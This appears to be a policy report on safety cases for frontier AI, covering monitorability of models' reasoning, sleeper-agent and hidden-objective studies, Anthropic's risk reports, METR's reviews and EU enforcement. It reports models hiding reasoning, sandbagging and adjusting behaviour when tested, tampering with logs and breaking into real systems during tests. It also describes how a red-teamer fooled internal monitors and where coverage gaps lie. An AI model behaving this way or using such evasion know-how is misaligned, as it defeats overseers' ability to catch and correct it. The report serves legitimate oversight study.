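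In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were generally poor at controlling what their reasoning showed. By December AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models that had been told to do this, so its results do not show how often models do it unprompted.

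Models can also do more without writing anything down. AISI measured this with mathematics problems, rating their difficulty by the time a strong student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve 40-minute problems with no written working, while no model AISI had previously tested could solve problems rated above 6 minutes. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over how much of Astra's thinking appears in its visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took part in the dispute, although he had co-written the 2025 paper, which asked developers to report such changes.

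The trend probably comes from how developers make models more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links unwritten reasoning to lower perplexity, meaning better prediction of text. It also finds that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable, but also describes monitorability as a "core pillar" of its safety cases.

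OpenAI also wants labs to use perplexity to measure progress towards its proposed limits. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects evidence that models reliably do more reasoning without writing it down as their perplexity improves. A limit on perplexity might therefore help to preserve visible reasoning, but labs that compete to improve their perplexity scores will make their models harder to monitor.

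AISI had expected some of this. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on interviews with 25 experts about how oversight of AI was likely to change. The follow-up in December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

Reading a model's reasoning is still useful. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully altered it. 凤凰网科技 also reports AISI's view that monitoring works best when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. A written plan to deceive is strong evidence that something is wrong, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that a model is aligned,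 especially since OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once told that a monitor was reading it.

### The record of earlier models

A developer can point out that people have used its earlier models for months without a catastrophe. This evidence comes from real use, so it largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. If the new model comes from similar training and behaves similarly, its predecessors' record should be some evidence that it is safe too.

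The dispute is over how similar the models are. As Littlewood and Strigini argued about software, a developer's record with earlier products is only weak evidence about a new one, even when the products are alike. A new model may also be able to do harm that earlier models could not, as with the jump from 6-minute to 40-minute problems. The earlier models may have behaved well partly because they were unable to do anything worse.

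The record also contains only the misbehaviour that somebody noticed, so poor monitoring makes it look better. Even so, it is no longer clean. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "Alignment is not solved" and cites recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing.

### Deliberately misaligned models and interpretability

Testers could learn how often they miss a misaligned model by studying models they know are misaligned, which researchers build by deliberately training a flaw into them. This is like planting known errors in a safety case to see whether reviewers find them.

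In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code in most situations but insert security flaws when a particular cue appeared. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this hidden behaviour. The researchers had instilled it deliberately, so the experiment did not show that ordinary training would produce it.

In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. They could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the team that failed could only use the model as a customer would. This suggests that an assessor needs much more access than a customer has. But four teams and one planted objective are too few to estimate a detection rate for models in general.

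Some of the successful teams used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It appeals to assessors because it might reveal a motive that the model neither acts on nor writes down. Anthropic researchers had already found that they could use a simple detector of internal activity to predict almost perfectly when the models with planted code flaws were about to misbehave. They cautioned that the detector might work so well only because of how they had built those models.

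The main dispute about both kinds of evidence is whether these findings apply to misalignment that arises by accident. An artificial flaw may be easier to find because its makers trained it in directly, or harder because they tried to hide it. To settle this, researchers would need naturally misaligned models whose motives they already knew, but discovering those motives is the problem they are trying to solve. AISI does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

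### The criticism from York

Feakins and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the name "safety case" without most of the engineering behind it. Published proposals are mostly about whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and the evidence they rely on is that testers could not find anything badly wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not because test aircraft did not crash.

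In the older industries, work on a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues would expect a frontier model's safety case to cover choices about training methods that might make the model's reasoning harder to read, and management decisions about whether to build a risky design at all. They object to a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at others. They also disagree with AI researchers who imply that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture matter only for weak models. Feakins and colleagues think a safe organisation becomes more necessary as models become more capable.

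Clymer and Buhl both justify safety cases partly by their use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues' deeper objection is that this record is no longer a reason to use safety cases for AI if researchers leave out the techniques those industries use.

The Hugging Face incident supports much of this criticism. OpenAI had not released the model, so a safety case about release would have come too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise says that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. OpenAI's September guidelines partly meet the objection, because they apply to training and require a plan for pausing runs if a new problem invalidates the case.

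However, the comparison with aircraft engines depends on designers knowing which decisions make the product safer. Nobody can yet calculate which training method will keep a model honest, the way an engineer can calculate how thick a turbine blade must be. A developer could document every decision and still not know whether its model was aligned. But the documentation would be useful, as evidence about development was at Sizewell B.

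Feakins and colleagues also criticise a suggestion that regulators turn parts of good AI safety cases into hard standards, because they say this would undermine the flexibility that justifies safety cases. Their objection seems too strict. HSE publishes assessment principles and templates, and Britain's nuclear regulator turned its special procedure for Sizewell B into written guidance, yet operators in both industries still write safety cases.

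In 2025, Habli and other York colleagues proposed their own approach, the BIG argument, which stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A BIG safety case weighs safety alongside matters such as privacy and fairness, connects technical evidence with evidence about the people and organisations involved, and follows established safety practice. It covers the whole system in its setting as well as the model. This would help an assessor judge an AI model used in a hospital, for example, where staff and procedures can catch some mistakes. But the assessor would still have to decide whether good behaviour in tests was evidence of alignment, and a broader case could become as unwieldy as the 800-page offshore cases.

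### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that developers should concentrate on safety cases. He thinks writing one would have bad "epistemic effects", because researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will reason less clearly about whether it is. This is close to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. Greenblatt would prefer researchers to collect evidence about the risks.

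Greenblatt also has a practical reason. He expects companies racing each other to go ahead even if they can't make a strong safety case. Effort spent on tests that could support a safety case might then be wasted, because a bad result would not change what the company did. He thinks it is more useful to produce evidence of danger that outsiders can understand.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should gather evidence about risks throughout development, so Greenblatt is really criticising badly made ones. This is correct as a definition, but the Nimrod case shows that capable organisations can produce a bad safety case even with a written procedure. Clymer instead expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. He says that working on safety cases made him take more seriously the problems that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use.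 Both this benefit and the bias are plausible, and no experiment seems to have measured which is larger. OpenAI's dissent report could reduce the bias if its author has enough time and independence.

Cotra shares Greenblatt's preference for evidence, but her reasons are that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify. She therefore wants outside investigators to generate and test hypotheses and to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the investigators' competence. Future assessors could compare a developer's safety case with the published results, but this offers little to someone who has to decide about a model now.

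### Facts, methods or tolerance of doubt

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and new measurements can change minds. For example, OpenAI and AISI both study whether models can control what they write in their reasoning, and the evidence became less reassuring within a year. Other disagreements persist because there is no accepted method for establishing the relevant facts.

An illustrative calculation shows how much can depend on such a fact. Suppose an assessor begins with a probability *a* that a model is aligned, and the model then passes every test. Assume that an aligned model would always pass and that a misaligned one would pass with probability *m*. The assessor's new probability that the model is aligned is

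a / (a + (1 − a) × m).

| Chance that a misaligned model would pass (*m*) | Result for an assessor who starts at 50% | Result for an assessor who starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 83% | 98% |
| 80% | 56% | 92% |
| 100% | 50% | 90% |

If the tests are good at exposing misaligned models, both assessors end up almost certain that a model that passes is aligned, even if they started with different views. If most misaligned models would pass, both finish close to where they began. Much of the argument about evaluation awareness, visible reasoning and planted flaws is about which of these is the case. This is a question of fact, but experts also disagree about which experiments could answer it. At Sizewell B, by contrast, people disputed whether statistical tests were necessary, but they had a formula for what a run without failures would prove.

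Two experts who agree that a model is 98 per cent likely to be aligned could still disagree about whether to release it, because they tolerate different amounts of doubt. One might think a 2 per cent chance of misalignment is far too high for a model that could do irreversible harm, while the other might expect safeguards to limit the harm or a less careful competitor to release something worse. Better evidence about the model would not settle that disagreement. A regulator could settle it by setting a limit, but would still need a defensible value for *m* to decide whether a model that had passed its tests met that limit.

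## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports that are closer to a safety case for frontier AI than any other public documents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports. METR has no legal power over Anthropic and no official standard to apply, so it had to work out for itself how to judge an argument about alignment.

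Anthropic started with a pilot report in October 2025 to practise for the "affirmative case" that its safety policy promised for any future model that passed a certain level of capability. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they chose the term "risk report" because "safety case" might have implied that Anthropic had reached a level of risk fixed in advance, while they meant only to describe the existing risk. This makes METR's task narrower than HSE's, because METR can agree that a risk is very low without deciding whether it is low enough.

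### The argument of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. It deals with misaligned models, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, known only as Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release.

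Anthropic describes eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. The model could hold back effort on safety research in general, or undermine particular projects. It could plant hidden flaws in code, or poison training data, to help later misaligned models. It could copy itself to computers outside the company, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

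The company then sorts misalignment into three types. Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it exists, for example because staff have seen it. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would affect the model's behaviour across a broad range of situations, and "context-dependent" if it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type, the expected harm is the probability *p* that the misalignment exists, times the harm *h* it would cause, times the share *u* of that harm which safeguards would fail to prevent. The total is

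p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃.

Anthropic does not put numbers on these terms. It argues for a rough level for most of them, in claims numbered 2 to 6:

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share left unprevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low in combination with harm (Claim 4) | Low in combination with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

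Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the dangers well enough. Claim 8 is that the risk of somebody deliberately engineering misalignment is low enough to leave out of the sum. Anthropic thought these arguments probably supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because of its uncertainty and some recent security incidents. In February it had rated the risk "very low".

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the claims one at a time in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doesn't know how anyone could measure its terms. He also points out that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", and would be inclined to say medium. Anthropic and Mowshowitz might therefore have the same probability in mind and still choose different words for it, whereas an offshore assessor can at least compare an operator's figure with a numerical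 limit.

### What depends on the first claim

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. A model with such capabilities could plan and act against its developers without leaving noticeable evidence. In the previous section's calculation, this amounts to Anthropic claiming that a misaligned model would have little chance of passing its tests.

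Claim 1 has no term of its own in the formula, but most of the table depends on it:

- Claim 2 loses much of its support if Claim 1 is false. Anthropic considers the known misalignment fairly harmless partly because it has seen no sign of a hidden motive behind it.
- Claim 3 assumes that staff would have noticed severe, pervasive misalignment in earlier models and in tests of the current ones.
- Claim 4 uses similar arguments to Claim 3, with less confidence.
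- Claim 5 assumes that a misaligned model would need several attempts to do serious harm, that monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then stop the rest.
- Claim 6 also relies partly on models being poor at concealment. Mowshowitz rejects it in any case, because pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed is unlikely to have been mitigated.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic concedes that many of its claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Claim 7 would mostly hold, since a list of dangers can be complete whether or not a model can hide. Claim 8 would hold in part, because it depends both on how hard it would be to get an engineered flaw past monitoring and on how few people would have a reason to try.

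Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 per cent chance that a model has a severe context-dependent misalignment that would lead it to attempt a catastrophe, and a 5 per cent chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The combined chance is 0.1 per cent. If Claim 1 is wrong and the model is good at concealment, its clean test results are less reassuring and monitors are less likely to catch it. The two figures might then be 10 per cent and 50 per cent, which gives a combined chance of 5 per cent, fifty times higher. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure of Claim 1 should put the overall risk at about 0.6 per cent, about 85 per cent of which comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is wrong. Better evidence for the other claims would barely change the result.

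Anthropic supports Claim 1 with tests in which models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing the right moment to act. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise these tests and do badly on purpose. He finds some reassurance in evidence from inside the models.

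For one experiment in the report, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward above all else, so that it often cheated on programming tasks. The model cheated significantly less when the researchers described a task as a test for cheating. But it often wrote in its reasoning that it was holding back because the test called for that, so anyone who read the reasoning could see that it was adjusting its behaviour to suit the test.

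### Watching the models at work

Claim 5 depends on monitoring how Anthropic's staff use the models, which the report describes in unusual detail. One monitor checks the models' output for most internal users, and another checks a quarter of the exchanges in which a common type of coding agent might take a consequential action. A second stage then filters out false alarms, and researchers review about 50 cases a week.

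If a model made ten harmful attempts in traffic where the monitor reads a random quarter, the monitor would have a 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent, chance of reading at least one. It would still have to recognise the attempt as harmful, and its alarm would have to get through the filter. In two of Anthropic's trials, the filter discarded most of the genuine alarms along with the false ones. Anthropic also admits that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, and that a sufficiently aware model could predict where some of the gaps in coverage are. A model that acted only in those gaps could make any number of attempts without being seen.

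A METR researcher tested this by working inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the role of a misaligned model. In its progress report for June, METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors "with modest effort". But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading his or her notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that disabling the monitors would be very hard for current models, because they need to write out their plans. This reassurance therefore also depends on Claim 1.

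### How METR graded the pilot

The pilot concerned Claude Opus 4, with some discussion of Opus 4.1, and had a simpler structure. Anthropic considered nine pathways. In one, which it had dropped by August 2026, a model leaks information to sabotage its developer. Anthropic made three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work; that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks; and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

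The second of these claims became Claim 1 in August 2026, but none of the eight main claims replaced the first. Models had become much better at long tasks, so Anthropic could no longer base as much of its argument on their limited capabilities.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses each claim in three ways. "Adequacy of information" asks whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps that it could easily have filled. "Analytical rigor" asks whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic was suitably confident in it. The third question is whether METR agreed with the claim, on the evidence in the report or from elsewhere. These are the results for the three general claims:

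| Claim about Opus 4 | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable at complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Cannot reliably hide its reasoning | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |

METR also sorted its individual objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR's final review lists 9 minor issues, 3 significant ones and no critical ones. This resembles the way HSE's specialists raise assessment issues and operators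 answer them, except that METR could not have stopped Anthropic from using the model.

Two of the three significant issues concerned concealment. Anthropic had argued that to hide a deceptive motive, Opus 4 would have to work out how to do so without writing anything down, which Anthropic thought very unlikely. METR replied that the model might not need an elaborate plan, because reinforcement learning could teach it not to mention certain things, as a person might learn to avoid a subject without deciding to. For the same reason, METR thought Opus 4 might recognise tests without visibly reasoning about them, which would weaken the alignment tests that Anthropic relied on heavily. The third issue was that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data at the company.

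METR's scheme shows readers clearly where METR disagreed, but the grades depend on what METR already believed about the conclusion. METR did not count the gap in the argument about concealment as critical, because experience with earlier models and Opus 4's "very limited capabilities" made the gap less worrying. Another reviewer who found the same gap, but was less sure that Opus 4 was weak, could reasonably have called the gap critical.

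### What METR could check

METR saw the full text of the pilot report, a draft review by another team at Anthropic, and samples of test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions on which METR's assessment depended. One was that the model had not been trained to make its written reasoning look misleadingly innocent.

This request led to the most useful discovery of the review. Anthropic first answered that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR had to know that the amount of pressure mattered and ask a second time, but nobody had to settle what counts as evidence of alignment.

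METR's checks were otherwise limited. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model. A company that set out to mislead METR could probably have succeeded. HSE can be misled in the same way, but it can prosecute an operator that lies.

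Anthropic mostly agreed with the two reviews. Bowman and colleagues did not endorse every concern, and thought that more time would have resolved some of the disagreements. They credited the exercise with changes to the company's threat models and to its training, which they hoped would make models' reasoning easier to monitor.

### The reviews of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It had promised to write one for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective" judgments about whether a model was capable enough to need one. Anthropic again argued that the risk was very low but not negligible.

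In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in some places. METR agreed with the report's conclusion, and was more confident in it because people had already been using Opus 4.6 for several weeks without a major incident.

METR's next review was more critical. In its first full Risk Report, also from February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), from May, found that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR criticised the overall argument and a staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone,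 but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since. Anthropic planned to revise the public report, and METR published an updated review alongside the original.

METR reviewed the August report in two parts. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the eight claims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The most important part of the argument was therefore examined much less thoroughly than the pilot, although the models were far more capable. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says METR questioned the report's methodology.

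The other part, on automated research, got closer scrutiny. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought the models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by AI doing the research. Anthropic had concluded that they had not.

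They could disagree about this because the threshold is hard to measure. In one test, Anthropic gave models research problems its staff had already solved and asked them to find the underlying cause. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8 per cent of them. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent, but a score like this doesn't show how much faster the whole company is working. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concedes that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were very uncertain.

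### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

In all these reviews METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk, even when it found serious faults in the argument. This was consistent because METR had other reasons to believe the conclusion, such as its own tests of the models' capabilities.

A regulator deciding whether to accept a safety case could not do the same so easily. HSE can refuse a case because a required demonstration is deficient, even if the inspector suspects the platform is safe. By that standard, METR's finding in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion would have been grounds for refusal. A regulator that supplied the missing reasons would defeat the purpose of making the operator write the case.

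METR also relied on evidence from weeks of public use, which a regulator deciding before release would not have had. The regulator would have had only the report, and METR found the February report insufficient by itself. A regulator could approve a limited release first and wait for results, but that would not help with a model like Model 2, which is never released and could do harm while in use inside the company. Before Anthropic's staff used Model 2 widely, the company carried out a shorter internal review and tried the model under stronger controls, but most of the evidence came from earlier versions of it.

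METR's reasons for confidence in 2025 have also weakened. It did not think unwritten reasoning mattered much in a model as limited as Opus 4. AISI's tests showed that by late 2026 models could solve far harder problems without writing anything down. The objection that METR graded as non-critical in the pilot now applies to the claim on which most of the argument depends. The first limitation Anthropic lists in the August report is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

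### The testing incidents

Two weeks before it published the August report, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside company had built the tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found the break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

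That search missed some transcripts. While gathering material for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

On 4 August, AISI reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. In this case the testers had given it internet access on purpose. In all five incidents the models were running without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is normal in such tests.

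Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, two alignment problems that the company had already described in earlier models. These problems are what the risk report calls known misalignment, which, according to Claim 2, does little harm. The incidents don't refute that claim, because none of them was a catastrophe, but they show that the known problems can lead a model to attack real systems.

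The incidents are not good evidence against Claim 1 either. The models left transcripts that were enough to identify the break-ins once somebody looked, and a model can escape attention without covert capabilities if nobody is reading its transcripts. The incidents do weaken the step from "we have not seen it" to "it is probably not there", which Anthropic uses repeatedly in Claims 2 to 5. Mowshowitz makes this point forcefully. Anthropic argued that it would notice if its models misbehaved badly, but it did not notice these break-ins until trouble at OpenAI prompted it to search.

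The fourth incident also weakens a reassurance in METR's March review. METR had taken some comfort from weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew then that an early version of the model had broken into a real system in January. METR's statement was still accurate, because the break-in happened in a test and not in public use.

Anthropic found a comparable lapse in a safeguard. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. On an oil platform, an inspector might have discovered that a control described in the safety case was switched off, but the public learned of this lapse because Anthropic chose to disclose it. The August report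 somewhat improved Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic because it revealed embarrassing facts that the company could have kept quiet.

### Redactions and the right to publish

For the pilot, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. METR understood informally that this review was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing. METR also assessed Anthropic's redactions to its own report and found them small and justified. It considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions were fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether any of the missing material affected METR's disagreements.

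In October 2026 Anthropic still had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or to redact any part of it, but it did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

Five days before that review was published, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members can use almost the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their analysis.

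Anthropic can still make redactions. Under the approach to risk assessment that METR published in October, METR may disclose that a company has made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. In November, METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. Greater access had improved METR's evidence, but readers could check less of it than they could in 2025 and have to trust METR's judgment, much as the British public has to trust HSE's judgment of safety cases it cannot read.

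METR has tried to depend less on each company's own account. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead of reviewing the companies' written arguments. It prefers regular assessments of a whole company to a review of each model at release. The companies could approve which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts collected in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the main finding was that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission for their own purposes. The models were still too bad at key parts of the process to do meaningful damage.

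### Whether METR is independent

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison is badly misleading. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. It refuses payment from AI developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme supported by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but cannot prove that anyone intended the money for METR. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

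Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria leave out friendships and shared offices, the kind of closeness that worried the two dissenters on Britain's Burgoyne committee in 1980. METR's published criticism is some evidence that such ties have not silenced it. METR said publicly in May that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not support the report's conclusion, and in November that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold. But outsiders can't tell what a more distant reviewer would have written after seeing the same private evidence.

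Gyges ranks METR's lack of authority as the least important objection, but it is probably the most important one when comparing METR with a regulator. HSE charges oil companies for assessing their safety cases, so taking money or services from the industry does not by itself prevent a regulator from refusing a case. But an oil company cannot dismiss HSE or operate without its acceptance. Anthropic invited METR in and could end the arrangement, and it did not have to act on METR's disagreement about the threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may also request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not done so for the August report and thinks it should next time.

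## What AI laws in Europe, the United States and Britain let a regulator judge

METR could tell Anthropic that an argument was weak, but Anthropic could still use the model. Since August 2026, officials in the European Union have had some of the power that METR lacks, and legislators in the United States and Britain are considering giving it to their own officials. No frontier AI law now in force in these places makes a developer wait for a regulator to accept its safety case, as the offshore regime does with operators. The laws differ in whether a developer must submit a safety argument, who judges it and by what test, whether that judge can stop the model, and who decides how much risk is acceptable.

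### The European model report

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to carry such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act does not specify how to do this or how much risk may remain.

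A voluntary Code of Practice supplies some of the detail. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), a company that signs the Code is presumed to comply with the Act. Other companies must show compliance another way. The Code's safety and security chapter requires each signatory to write a framework for managing risk across all its models, then a report for each model. In each report, the company must explain why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, how much margin it has left for error, and what would invalidate that explanation. A good safety case covers much the same points. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must consider, so a model report should include an argument about alignment, or about safeguards that make alignment matter less.

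The company also decides what counts as acceptable. The Code requires it to define tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and to plan safeguards for each tier. One company might put a model in a higher tier once the model can evade a monitor in 1 attempt out of 10, while another might do so only once the model succeeds in half of its attempts. A company that finds the risk unacceptable by its own criteria must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

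Signatories send their model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, usually by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can object to a report, but the company does not need its acceptance. An offshore operator also chooses many of its own performance standards, but HSE has to accept them.

### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company must provide access to the model. Article 93 lets it request corrective measures, up to withdrawing the model from the market.

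A company that ignores such a request can be fined. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum as 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, had found the office very cooperative until then. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Mills (2026) reports more than 30 recipients in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. The questions were split into two tracks, one on safety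 and one on copyright and transparency (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026).

The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's incidents. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the requests concerned the break-ins at Hugging Face and at three organisations that an Anthropic model had entered. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

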